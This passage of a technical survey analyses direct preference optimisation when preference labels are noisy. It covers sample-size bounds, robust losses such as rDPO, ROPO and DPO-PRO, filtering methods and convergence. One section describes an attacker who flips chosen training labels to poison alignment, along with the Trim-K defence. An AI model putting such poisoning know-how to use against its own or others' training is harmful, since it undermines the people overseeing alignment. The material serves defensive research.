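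Let E be the typical error in the margin, meaning the root-mean-square difference between the fitted h and the true h over the training pairs. For a log-linear policy, h is linear in the parameters, so E is also a way of measuring parameter error. If the training pairs themselves vary along every feature direction, then with probability at least 1−δ,

E ≤ C/(cβ(1−2ε)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a fixed number that the proof leaves unspecified and c is the curvature constant, the smallest slope of the logistic function over the permitted margins. A second theorem converts this into reward:

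suboptimality gap ≤ r_max · √(κ/2) · E.

Here κ is a coverage constant. It is the largest ratio between how much a combination of features varies under a policy in the class and how much it varies under the reference policy. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that κ can reasonably be about as large as d.

The "best policy" in this gap is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. In the toy example with responses A, B and C, that policy scores 1.35 on average, while always answering C would score 2. The theorem does not bound this 0.65 difference.

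Putting the two bounds together and dropping constants, the number of labels that guarantees a gap of at most Δ is

n ≈ κd / (Δ²c²β²(1−2ε)²).

Halving the gap takes four times as many labels. For a small problem with d = 10, κ = 10, β = 1, rewards up to 1 and log-odds up to 2, the formula gives about 900,000 clean labels for a gap of 0.1, or 2.5 million with 20% flips. That is far more than one would expect to need to fit ten parameters, so the formula is more useful for showing how the number of labels scales than for estimating how many to collect.

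If the training pairs leave some feature direction almost unobserved, the proof still holds, but the bound has an extra term of order √κ·(d/n)^(1/4). Halving that term requires sixteen times as many labels.

### Why the proof works

Most of the argument is standard for logistic regression. At the true parameters, the slope of the loss would be zero with unlimited labels, but the randomness in n labels moves it slightly off zero. Each pair contributes the product of β, its feature difference, and a random number with mean zero and size at most 1. Averaged over n pairs in d dimensions, these contributions give a slope of size about β√(d/n), in a norm that adjusts for how much each feature varies.

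Then look at the curvature. Multiplying the rDPO loss by 1−2ε does not move its minimiser, and makes the effect of the flips easy to see. The second derivative becomes (1−2ε)β²σ′(u) times the squared feature differences, and σ′(u) is at least c. If a loss has a slope s at some point and curves upwards at a rate of at least k, its minimiser is within about s/k of that point. Dividing gives

β√(d/n) / (cβ²(1−2ε)) = √(d/n) / (cβ(1−2ε)),

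which is the theorem. Flips leave the noise in the slope about as large as before but flatten the bowl, so the same noise moves the minimiser further.

Four more steps turn the parameter error into a bound on the difference in reward. The average rewards of two policies differ by at most r_max times the total variation distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities). Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of the KL divergence. For log-linear policies, the KL divergence is half the squared parameter error, weighted by how much the features vary under some policy between the two. The coverage condition replaces that unknown policy with the reference policy, which introduces a dependence on κ.

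### What flips and strong preferences cost

The factor 1/(1−2ε)² in the sample size stays small under moderate noise but grows rapidly as ε approaches 0.5. It is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1, 4 at ε = 0.25, 25 at ε = 0.4 and 100 at ε = 0.45.

However, this is a ratio of two upper bounds, and the actual ratio of labels needed can be higher. To show how much higher, the table uses the standard large-sample formula for a single pair to calculate how many labels bring the standard error of the estimated log-odds down to 0.1.

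| True probability p | Clean labels | Labels with 20% flips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 1,100 | 2.8 |
| 0.80 | 630 | 2,400 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 2,100 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 460,000 | 46 |

At an even split, the ratio is exactly 1/(1−2ε)², or about 2.8 when 20% of labels are flipped. It is much larger for lopsided pairs. When p = 0.99, clean labels hardly vary, so a rare dissenting label is informative, but with 20% flips dissenting labels are common and nearly all are errors.

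The theorem hides this effect in the curvature constant. If U is the largest log-odds that the policy class permits, then

c = 1/(2 + e^U + e^(−U)).

The value of c is 0.197 for U = 1, 0.045 for U = 3, 0.0066 for U = 5 and 0.000045 for U = 10. The sample size depends on 1/c², which is 26, 490, 23,000 and 490 million respectively. Raising U, the largest permitted log-odds, by 1 multiplies the number of labels needed by about e², or 7.4. For a class to express 99% agreement on a pair, U must be at least 4.6.

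U is proportional to β times the cap on the policy's scores, so a large β makes c tiny, while a small β makes the factor 1/β² large. The bound is therefore useless at both extremes, which Chowdhury and colleagues take as a reason to tune β carefully.

Exponential growth also appears in methods that fit a reward model first. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a sample size proportional to exp(2·r_max)·d for linear rewards. Such bounds are pessimistic because the proofs assign the smallest permitted slope to every pair, although most pairs in a dataset may be far from the limit. With clean labels, the rDPO proof also overstates the randomness in the labels. It caps each pair's random contribution at 1, but labels vary less on a lopsided pair, and the large-sample formula then grows like 1/c instead of 1/c². Flips remove this slower growth by making labels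 vary on every pair, which is why the last row of the table has such a high ratio.

### Neural policies

Chowdhury and colleagues also state the parameter theorem for neural networks with smooth outputs. The bound then has an additional term, roughly

B·√( α₂/(cβ(1−2ε)) + α₁α₂B ),

where B is the cap on the size of the parameter vector, α₁ bounds the slope of the network's output in its parameters and α₂ bounds the second derivative. The number of labels does not appear in it.

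The term comes from the curvature step. For a log-linear policy, α₂ is zero and all the curvature of the loss comes from the logistic function. A neural network adds curvature of its own, which can cancel the loss's upward curve. The loss may have flat stretches or several minima, so a small slope at the true parameters no longer implies that the minimiser is nearby. The proof allows for the worst case by adding a constant error.

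Even slight curvature makes the bound too loose to be useful. With U = 3, β = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and α₂ = 0.001, its first part alone is about 0.6B if the unspecified constant is 1, and no two permitted parameter vectors are more than 2B apart. This doesn't show that real networks have an error that never goes away. At the true parameters, the term that causes this looseness has mean zero, so it averages out as labels accumulate, and a finer proof might shrink it there. Ruling out a minimum far from the true parameters would be harder.

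### Comparison with learning a reward model

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare DPO with RLHF. They assume Bradley-Terry labels without additional flips, finitely many prompts and responses, rewards between 0 and 1 that are linear in d_R features, log-linear policies with d_P parameters, and exact optimisation. Ignoring coverage constants and logarithms, the suboptimality gaps are

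RLHF: √(d_R/n) + discrepancy

DPO: d_P/(βn) + discrepancy.

They measure the gap against the policy with the highest reward, without a KL penalty. The discrepancy is the reward a method loses by optimising the penalised objective instead of reward alone. It is at most β times the KL divergence between the highest-reward policy and the reference policy. In the toy example this divergence is 1.61, so the discrepancy is at most 0.16 when β = 0.1.

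DPO's error falls as 1/n here, whereas the rDPO theorem has 1/√n. The parameter error shrinks at the same rate in both results, but this one measures the loss in the penalised objective and rDPO's measures the loss in true reward. The penalised objective is flat at its maximum, so a small parameter error lowers it by an amount proportional to the error's square. True reward is still rising at that point, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves, so the loss in true reward is proportional to the error itself. Substituting rDPO's parameter error into Nika and colleagues' argument would change the DPO term to d_P/(β(1−2ε)²n), and the sample size would again grow by a factor of 1/(1−2ε)².

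For a fixed β, more data shrinks DPO's first term but doesn't change the discrepancy. Nika and colleagues therefore suggest setting β = √(d_P/n), which makes the DPO term √(d_P/n), the same rate as for RLHF. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 labels, both β and the term equal 0.1. But this choice conflicts with the theorem's condition that parameter size stays within a fixed bound. Halving β doubles the distance between the optimal parameters and the reference ones, so as β shrinks, the optimal parameters eventually exceed any such bound.

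At matched rates, learning the reward first takes fewer labels if the reward needs far fewer parameters than the policy that maximises it. If the reward and policy have equal dimension, neither method has an advantage in d or n.

### Could a better method need fewer labels?

Lower bounds answer this, because they apply to every possible method. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove one for estimating a linear Bradley-Terry reward from randomised labels. They state it in terms of a privacy budget. Converted to a flip rate, it says that for large n the expected squared parameter error, in the same norm as before, is at least of order

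(d/n) · (1 + ε²/(1−2ε)²).

The squared rDPO bound has 1/(1−2ε)² in place of the bracket. The two differ by at most a factor of 5 and grow at the same rate as ε approaches one half. DPO with a log-linear policy is the same logistic regression with rescaled parameters, so the lower bound also applies to DPO. Apart from constants and the curvature factor, no method can improve on the rate √(d/n)/(1−2ε) for estimating the parameters.

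Results for related problems agree. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) studies a learner that makes guesses one at a time and gets a comparison bit after each. Independent flips of these bits raise the learner's unavoidable total loss by the same factor of 1/(1−2ε)². For clean labels, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that the absolute parameter errors sum to at least the order of d/√n, times the square root of a coverage constant, for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from a fixed starting policy, including DPO. This corresponds to a Euclidean error of order √(d/n). Nika and colleagues cite an earlier result that no method can guarantee a gap in true reward below the order of √(d_R/n).

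The dependence on c is less settled because the lower bound for randomised labels does not include c. The closest evidence comes from active learning, where the learner chooses which pairs to label. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the leading terms of the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 1/(8c). This maximum is about 3 if log-odds can reach 3 and about 19 if they can reach 5, so the bounds are close only when preferences are mild.

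### The IMDb experiment

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on a task where they controlled the noise. GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, had to continue film reviews from the IMDb website in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They generated four continuations for each opening, kept the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and trained on 10,000 of them after flipping each label with a probability of 40%. The mean rewards after 1,000 steps were:

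| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The first four are in the order expected from their minimisers. The classifier decided every clean label, so p is effectively 1 on each pair. With 40% flips, the optimal log-odds are therefore 0.41 for DPO and 0.08 for cDPO. For rDPO they are unbounded, as they are for DPO on clean labels. rDPO had already reached 0.99 after 200 steps, while DPO was at 0.93, fell to 0.72 at 400 steps and then rose to 0.88.

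The experiment is a weak test of the theorem. Labels with p = 1 have no finite true log-odds, which violates the assumption of bounded parameters, and the rewards had little room to rise above 0.99. The true flip rate was known by construction. The number of training pairs was the same throughout, so the results do not test the predicted 25-fold increase. The ranking also changed with the training method. When reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on the flipped labels, smoothing beat the uncorrected loss by 0.87 to 0.78, and the corrected loss reached 0.94.

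They also trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, where nobody knows the flip rate. They tried assumed rates from 10% to 40% and got the best accuracy on held-out labels with 10%, well below the 25% that Im and Li give for this dataset. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

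## Can a different loss cope with noise that is unknown, uneven or adversarial?

The rDPO correction needs the flip rate as an input and assumes it is the same for every pair. This suits labels that annotators randomise for privacy, because whoever designs the randomisation chooses the rate. With ordinary labels, nobody knows the rate, it probably varies from pair to pair, and some errors may be deliberate.

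### Losses that uniform flips cannot move

As before, u is the policy's log-odds for the labelled response, but ℓ can now be any loss. Suppose the losses on a label and on its reverse always add up to the same constant S:

ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) = S for every u.

If labels flip at a rate ε, the expected loss on a true label is then

(1−ε)·ℓ(u) + ε·ℓ(−u) = (1−2ε)·ℓ(u) + εS.

The flips shrink the loss by a fixed factor and add a constant. If ε is below 0.5, training with unlimited labels therefore has the same minimiser as on clean data, and nobody has to know ε. This is the symmetric-loss condition, which Liang and colleagues take from earlier work on classification with noisy labels.

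The logistic loss fails the condition. The sum of its values at u and −u is 1.39 when u = 0 and 3.10 when u = 3, and it keeps growing with |u|, so flipped labels penalize confident predictions and pull the log-odds towards zero. The sigmoid loss σ(−u) satisfies the condition with S = 1, because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1.

A drawback of the sigmoid loss is that its minimiser identifies which response most people prefer but not how strong the preference is. If a share p of clean labels favours a response, the expected loss is p − (2p−1)·σ(u). For any p above one half, this keeps falling as u grows, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority have the same target of infinite log-odds. How far the policy moves then depends on a cap on its parameters or on when training stops.

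The sigmoid loss is also harder to optimise. When the policy strongly favours the response the label rejects, at u = −5, the label's weight in the gradient is 0.99 under DPO and 0.007 under the sigmoid loss. The small weight helps if the label is wrong, but if the policy is wrong, it hardly learns from the label. A straight line is the only convex loss that avoids this trade-off, because the condition makes ℓ(u) equal to S − ℓ(−u), so a convex ℓ must also be concave. But a straight line gives every label the same weight, however well the policy already fits it.

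When the flip rate εᵢ varies between pairs, the loss on pair i shrinks by a factor of 1−2εᵢ. A policy that can fit each pair separately still has the same minimiser as long as every εᵢ is below 0.5. A less flexible policy has to trade pairs off against each other, and the noisier ones count for less. A symmetric loss also can't undo a bias that changes the majority. In the earlier example, a preference for long responses turned a 60% majority into 42% of the recorded labels, so the sigmoid loss would favour the wrong response.

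### ROPO: a mixed loss and a filter

Liang and colleagues build their method, ROPO, on a mixture of the two losses:

ROPO loss = 4α/(1+α)² · [−log σ(u) + α·σ(−u)].

In their main experiments, α is 14, so the sigmoid part dominates. They keep some of the DPO loss because its softer targets may stop the model from ignoring minority preferences.

ROPO's noise-tolerance theorem assumes random flips at a single rate below 50%, and it covers only the sigmoid part of the loss. The full mixture is not symmetric, so flips still move its minimiser, though less than DPO's. For a pair with p = 0.8 and unlimited labels, ROPO's minimiser with α = 14 predicts 97.8% on clean labels and 94.4% when 20% of labels are flipped. DPO's predicts 80% and 68%. ROPO therefore shifts by about 3 points instead of 12, but it overstates the preference in both cases.

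ROPO also discards the pairs with the highest losses after a round of training (Liang and colleagues recommend discarding 20%) and trains again on the rest. For each discarded pair, it samples new responses from the model, labels them as worse than the original two, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss. Liang and colleagues prove that alternating between training and filtering converges, because the objective never rises and cannot go below zero. This shows that the training loss settles, but not that the discarded labels are the wrong ones.

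The ROPO paper also argues that the sigmoid loss is better at exposing flipped labels. In the earlier example, a policy trained with DPO may have to be within 4 percentage points of its final predictions before a flipped label reliably has a higher loss than a correct one. With the sigmoid loss, 50 points is close enough. But the sigmoid loss's final predictions are 0 or 1, so being within 50 points only means ranking the pair correctly. For any given policy, the DPO, sigmoid and ROPO losses all put the labels in the same order, because each always falls as u rises. Any advantage in filtering must therefore come from the policy that ROPO training produces. ROPO did have an advantage in the paper's test on summaries of Reddit posts, where 60% of the labels with the highest losses were flipped, compared with about 34% under DPO.

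In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. With Mistral-7B on the Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from 63% with no added flips to 50% with 40%, while ROPO's fell from 79% to 76%. They attribute ROPO's 16-point lead with no added flips to noise already in the data, but it could also come from the freshly sampled responses that ROPO trains on and DPO does not.

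A test of ROPO's separate parts on UltraFeedback, a dialogue dataset, is more informative. Raising the share of added flips from zero to 40% lowered DPO's score by 7.9 points. The drop was 2.9 points with the ROPO loss alone and 1.4 with the loss and filter together. Without added flips, the ROPO loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO.

### Guarding against a set of possible preferences

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the expected loss with the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the data. Some earlier versions for DPO let the prompts and responses vary as well as the labels. Kim and colleagues consider that too cautious, and their method, DPO-PRO, varies only the preference probability. It needs a soft label q for each pair, such as the average of several votes, and considers every probability p that satisfies

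(p − q)² ≤ ρ·q(1−q),

where ρ sets the size of the set. The worst case is always the p furthest towards the response that the policy currently disfavours, so no search is necessary. Because ℓ(−u) − ℓ(u) = u for the logistic loss, the result is simply

DPO-PRO loss = DPO loss + |u|·√(ρ·q(1−q)),

with an adjustment where p would leave the range from 0 to 1. The penalty on confident predictions is heaviest for evenly split pairs.

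If the true preference probability is in the set, the DPO-PRO loss is at least as high as the clean DPO loss for every policy, so minimising it limits how high the clean loss can be. This follows from the construction, but Kim and colleagues do not prove that the method recovers the clean optimum. Under uniform flips, it ends up further from that optimum than DPO does. With p = 80% and 20% flips, q is 68%, and DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 predicts 53%. The set contains the true 80%, but it also contains probabilities on the other side of q, and the method hedges against those. At this ρ, every pair with q between 35% and 65% gets a margin of zero.

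If each pair has only one yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing the labels first if a developer still wants protection.

They trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, on UltraFeedback with soft labels from a reward model. To imitate flips, they mixed each label with its reverse. In their summary, they say DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on reward-model metrics, but their results for 30% flips contradict this. The best DPO-PRO setting had a win rate of 27.8%, compared with 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO, an earlier distributionally robust method. At 60% flips, it had a win rate of 24.1%, compared with 21.8% for DPO and 21.4% for Dr. DPO. Labels that are wrong 60% of the time favour the worse response on balance, so a method that learns less from them does less damage.

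In a second task, a model wrote reward functions for scheduling calls to users of a maternal health programme. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO-PRO had a win rate of 64% and DPO had 45%. With no flips, DPO-PRO had 35% and DPO had 55%. Noise is unlikely to have made DPO-PRO 29 points better, so these comparisons probably have large random errors.

### A fixed number of hostile flips

An attacker can choose which labels to reverse, and the obvious targets are the pairs that influence training most. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, preprint, October 2026) considers an attacker who can reverse any K of the N labels after seeing the data.

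Their defence uses the fact that, for a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label changes its DPO gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on what the policy currently predicts. Let v be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. The gradient on the pair is −β·σ(−u)·v, and flipping the label changes it to β·σ(u)·v, a difference of βv. The defender can therefore calculate the size of this change, β‖v‖, for every pair before training and without knowing which labels are wrong. Trim-K discards the K pairs with the largest values and runs DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but reduces their weights.

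The theorem compares the result with DPO trained on all N pairs with clean labels. For every attack of at most K flips, the two gradients differ by at most

Δ = (change in the clean gradient due to discarding pairs) + K·δ/(N−K),

where δ is the largest impact among the pairs that remain. If gradient descent stays in a bounded region and the step size is small enough, the trained parameters differ by at most Δ/μ at every step. Here μ is the curvature of the loss, which is β² times the curvature constant c times the smallest amount by which the pairs vary in any feature direction. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most ½(Δ/μ)².

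Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 labels are flipped, β is 1 and every flip has an impact of 1. Using Yang and colleagues' worst-case formula for the first term of Δ, the total is 0.030. If log-odds can reach 3 and the features vary equally in ten directions, μ is 0.0045, so the parameters could be up to 6.7 apart. No two parameter vectors in that region are more than 6 apart, so the bound rules nothing out. With 100 flips, the bound drops to 0.66.

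The same argument gives a smaller bound for plain DPO. Without trimming, K flips shift the gradient by at most the sum of the K largest impacts divided by N, which is 0.010 in the example with 1,000 flips. Trim-K's worst-case bound contains that sum plus two other terms, so it can never be lower. Trimming has the better guarantee only if the discarded pairs would have had much the same effect on the policy as the rest, because the first term of Δ is then far smaller than its worst case. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rank methods.

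Their main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with a log-linear policy on sentence embeddings in place of a language model. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, and the defender knew K. When the attacker picked the pairs with the largest impacts, the KL divergence from the clean DPO policy was 0.155 for DPO and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the ideal case for Trim-K because it discards the same pairs that the attacker flipped.

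A second attack steered training towards a policy the attacker chose. The best method against it combined trimming with a penalty on moving far from the reference parameters, and reached 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. When fewer labels were flipped, discarding good data could do more harm than the attack. The guarantee no longer applies if the defender sets K too low.

### When can flipped labels be identified?

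Trim-K discards pairs without trying to find out which labels are wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, another preprint from October 2026, try to find them. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

w·σ(u) + (1−w)·σ(−u).

A weight of 1 gives the DPO loss, a weight of ½ makes the label irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. If each label's weight could be chosen freely, any policy could fit any dataset by reversing the labels that conflict with it, so the method penalizes weights that differ from 1.

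Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit. The algorithm then divides each label's log-odds by a robust measure of the spread of log-odds across the dataset. A label keeps a weight of 1 unless the policy's log-odds disagree with it by more than a set threshold. Beyond that threshold, the weight falls as the disagreement grows. If the weight falls far enough, the next update sets it to 0. The algorithm then trains the policy with the new weights and repeats the cycle.

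Luo and colleagues first prove a limit for all such methods. Suppose someone knows the true log-odds u of a pair and has to decide from one label whether it was flipped. If flips and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is 1/(1+e^|u|), which is 27% at log-odds of 1 and 5% at 3. The pattern is similar at a more realistic flip rate of 20%. A label against the favoured response is then a flip 83% of the time when the log-odds are 3, but only 40% of the time when they are 1, and otherwise it is an honest minority opinion.

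Classifying every label correctly in a dataset of n comparisons requires log-odds slightly above log n on every pair, or about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs. If a fixed share of the pairs has log-odds below some constant, the chance that any method classifies every label correctly approaches zero as the dataset grows.

They also prove statistical convergence for an idealised version of RW-DPO. A fixed share of labels may be flipped, and the flips may depend on the features. As n grows, the method finds the direction of the true parameter vector, and the shares of missed flips and false alarms tend to zero, if

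- log-odds are linear in a fixed number of features, and few pairs are close calls;
- preferences become stronger as the dataset grows, with a scale that increases faster than log n;
- the initial DPO fit already points in the right direction in the limit;
- the cut shrinks to zero.

Under the second condition, honest disagreement disappears in the limit, so nearly every surprising label is an error. But in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the rewards stay fixed however much data arrives. The third condition holds for plain DPO if the flips are random and the features are symmetric, but it can fail if the flips are concentrated on particular features. As with the sigmoid loss, the guarantee covers which response is better but not by how much.

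The theorem also covers only a fixed number of cycles, and its error bound grows by a factor of at least 3.4 with each cycle. All the settings in the experiments violate the theorem's condition on the cut. A supplementary result covers some of these settings, but not those used for the language model.

In simulations with 10% to 40% random flips, the average relative error in the parameters was 0.38 for RW-DPO, 0.41 for rDPO and 0.63 for DPO. The error in direction was 0.38 for all three, so random flips mainly distorted the scale of the parameters. When only clear-cut labels were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the clean ones.

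The language model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. A reward model compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained with DPO on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO, given the true rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
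| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels here, and at least half of its flags were false alarms. PLC-DPO, a rival method that blends each label with its reverse, did just as well even though its correction targeted flipped labels no better than chance. Both also beat DPO when there were no flips, with 53% and 54%. Identifying flipped labels therefore doesn't explain most of the gain. The gain may instead come from making the policy less confident in the labels, which both methods do.

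Qu and colleagues have another way to weight pairs individually. Their recovery theorem, covered earlier, relies on a set of clean labels, but the method they tested doesn't use one. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then chooses weights that keep the policy's preference between the two responses stable across both versions of the prompt. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, because a policy that is consistently wrong or has no preference is also stable.

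### What ratings add

Some datasets contain a score for each response as well as a label for each pair. The preprint by Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, offers two main ways to use the rating gap g, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's:

RDPO loss = −log σ(βh − (β/β₁)·g)

ML-RDPO loss = −log σ(βh) + (g − βh)²/(2V).

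RDPO (unrelated to rDPO) adds the ratings to the reward, and the developer sets a small β₁ when they trust the ratings. ML-RDPO adds to the DPO loss a squared penalty for departing from the rating gap, where V is the assumed variance of the error in that gap.

Ratings help most where preferences are strong. Once 99% of annotators prefer one response, further increases in the reward difference barely change the labels, which is why sample sizes for DPO grow exponentially with the reward range R. The gap between ratings, however, keeps growing with the reward difference. For ML-RDPO, Viano and colleagues prove that, leaving aside coverage and the size of the policy class, the number of comparisons grows with the smaller of e^R·R² and R² + V. With R = 5 and V = 1, these two quantities are 3,710 and 26. The theorem assumes that rating errors are Gaussian, centred on the true gap and independent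 of the labels.

RDPO's theorem requires no assumption about how the ratings are wrong. Its bound on the suboptimality gap, measured in a KL-penalised objective, is proportional to the square root of either DPO's own error or the mean squared error of the rating gaps, whichever is smaller. DPO's guarantee therefore still holds when the ratings are bad, provided that the developer sets β₁ from the ratio of the two errors. In practice both errors are unknown, and Viano and colleagues tuned β₁ by experiment.

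They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by swapping the scores of the two responses in 10% and 30% of the training pairs. Performance fell quickly as swaps increased with β₁ = 1/40, which makes training rely heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed with β₁ = 1/10. Adding random noise to the scores gave a similar result.

The swaps did not change the preference labels, and both theorems assume Bradley-Terry labels without flips. But ratings should also help with flipped labels. Reversing a label changes the sign of both g and h, so the rating term in ML-RDPO stays the same. For p = 0.8 and 20% flips, DPO's log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75, while ML-RDPO's fall only to 1.28 if the rating gap is accurate and V = 1. This benefit disappears if the same mistake produced both the rating and the label.

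### Comparing the guarantees

Each of these results measures success against a different target.

| Method | Noise allowed | What the developer must supply | What the theory bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid loss | random flips below 50% | nothing | which response the optimal policy favours, with unlimited labels |
| DPO-PRO | any probabilities close to the soft labels | soft labels and ρ | worst-case loss over the set |
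| Trim-K | any K flips | an upper limit on K | distance to the policy that DPO learns from clean labels |
| RW-DPO | a fixed share of flips | a starting fit in the right direction | direction of the true parameters, and the share of flips missed |
| RDPO | any errors in ratings, none in labels | the size of those errors | shortfall in KL-penalised reward from the best policy |

The first and fourth of these results don't bound the suboptimality gap in reward. Knowing which response is better doesn't fix the size of the margins, and the margins determine how far the policy moves.

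Pinsker's inequality converts Trim-K's KL bound into a bound on expected reward. In the example with 100 flips among 100,000 labels, the expected reward is within 0.33·r_max of what DPO would achieve with clean labels. To compare the policy with the best one, we must also add the estimation error of DPO trained on clean labels, which the rDPO theorem bounds when the flip rate is zero.

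## Does gradient descent converge on noisy labels, and what if training stops early?

The rDPO theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimiser of the loss. Whether gradient descent can do that depends mainly on the kind of policy and on whether the labels contradict one another. Flipped labels rarely prevent convergence, but they change the solution that training reaches.

### When is the loss convex?

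For a log-linear policy, the normalising constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin:

h = (θ − θ_ref)·v.

Here v is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's, and θ and θ_ref are the parameter vectors of the policy and the reference policy. The DPO loss −log σ(βh) is convex in h, and h is linear in θ, so the loss is convex in θ and any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum. This also covers tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every response to every prompt.

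Flipping a label only changes the sign of v, so the loss is as convex on noisy labels as on clean ones. In both cases, gradient descent with small enough steps gets as close as you like to the lowest achievable loss.

For language models, the loss need not be convex, even if every token's probability is log-linear. These models generate one token at a time, and each token's probability has its own normalising constant, which depends on the text so far. Once two responses diverge, their constants differ and no longer cancel, so the margin contains a difference of convex functions. For such models, theorems usually guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where the slope is zero but the loss may not be the lowest possible.

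Gradient descent can be slow even though the loss is convex, because the curvature shrinks as the log-odds grow. The rDPO bound assumes a cap on the parameters and pairs that vary in every feature direction, and these conditions keep the curvature above a fixed positive minimum. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this for the expected DPO loss and for a worst-case version of it. Nika and colleagues use a weaker property, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, in which half the squared slope is at least a constant times the excess loss. Under either property, if the minimiser lies inside the cap, the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is called linear convergence.

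### When is there no finite minimiser?

Suppose each pair has one label, as in most datasets, and the policy can fit every label, meaning that some direction w in parameter space has w·v > 0 for every pair. Moving θ along w raises every margin and lowers every term of the loss. The loss approaches zero without reaching it, its gradient is never zero, and the parameters grow without limit.

Flipped labels don't prevent this. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as pairs, such a direction exists for every possible set of labels. A model with billions of parameters and 100,000 pairs can probably fit all its flipped labels along with the correct ones.

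The divergence is slow. With a single label on a single pair, and steps small enough to treat training as continuous, the log-odds u after training time t satisfy

u + e^u = 1 + t,

in units where u moves at speed σ(−u). They reach 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3. If the label was a flip, the policy is 99% sure of the wrong preference by t = 100.

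If a pair has been labelled both ways, with k of its n labels favouring one response, the loss is lowest at a finite value, u = log(k/(n−k)). This is 1.39 for a split of 8 to 2 and zero for an even split. Pairs that share features can also contradict each other. In general, the loss for a log-linear policy has a finite minimiser unless moving the parameters in some direction raises the margin on at least one pair and lowers it on none.

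Noise can therefore create a finite minimiser where clean data has none. If a pair has 100 labels and a true preference of 99%, clean labels are unanimous 37% of the time, and the optimal margin is then infinite. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, unanimity is practically impossible, so a finite minimiser exists, but it tends to be near 1.35 instead of the correct 4.60.

A cap on the parameters, like the one Nika and colleagues use, also guarantees a minimiser. If the policy can fit every label, that minimiser is at the cap, so the cap determines how large the margins become. IPO doesn't need a cap on a single pair because its squared loss has a finite target margin.

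### Which pairs make training fastest?

When a finite target exists, the rate of convergence depends on which pairs the learner trains on. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) analyze this rate in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* for tabular policies with a finite set of responses Y. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1, start from the reference policy and use a step size of 1/(β²|Y|). In the first part of their analysis, training uses the exact gradient, as if there were unlimited clean labels on every pair.

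They track the difference between the true reward gap for two responses and the implicit one, and bound its absolute value after T steps.

| How pairs are drawn | Bound on the error | Steps to guarantee an error below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 0.588^T | 27 |
| Half guided by true rewards | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 5 |
| Half guided by the policy's implicit rewards | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 5 |

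At each step, uniform sampling removes a roughly constant share of the error, while the guided samplers approximately square the error, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

The reason is the shape of the logistic function. A pair's contribution to the gradient is the error in its predicted probability. For a small error in the log-odds z, that is the error times the slope σ′(z), so pairs with a wide reward gap give a weak signal. The guided samplers mix uniform draws with draws that match a likely winner against a likely loser. Together these give each pair a weight proportional to

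2 + e^z + e^(−z) = 1/σ′(z),

which cancels the slope exactly. At the chosen step size, one step then removes the whole error except for a quadratic remainder.

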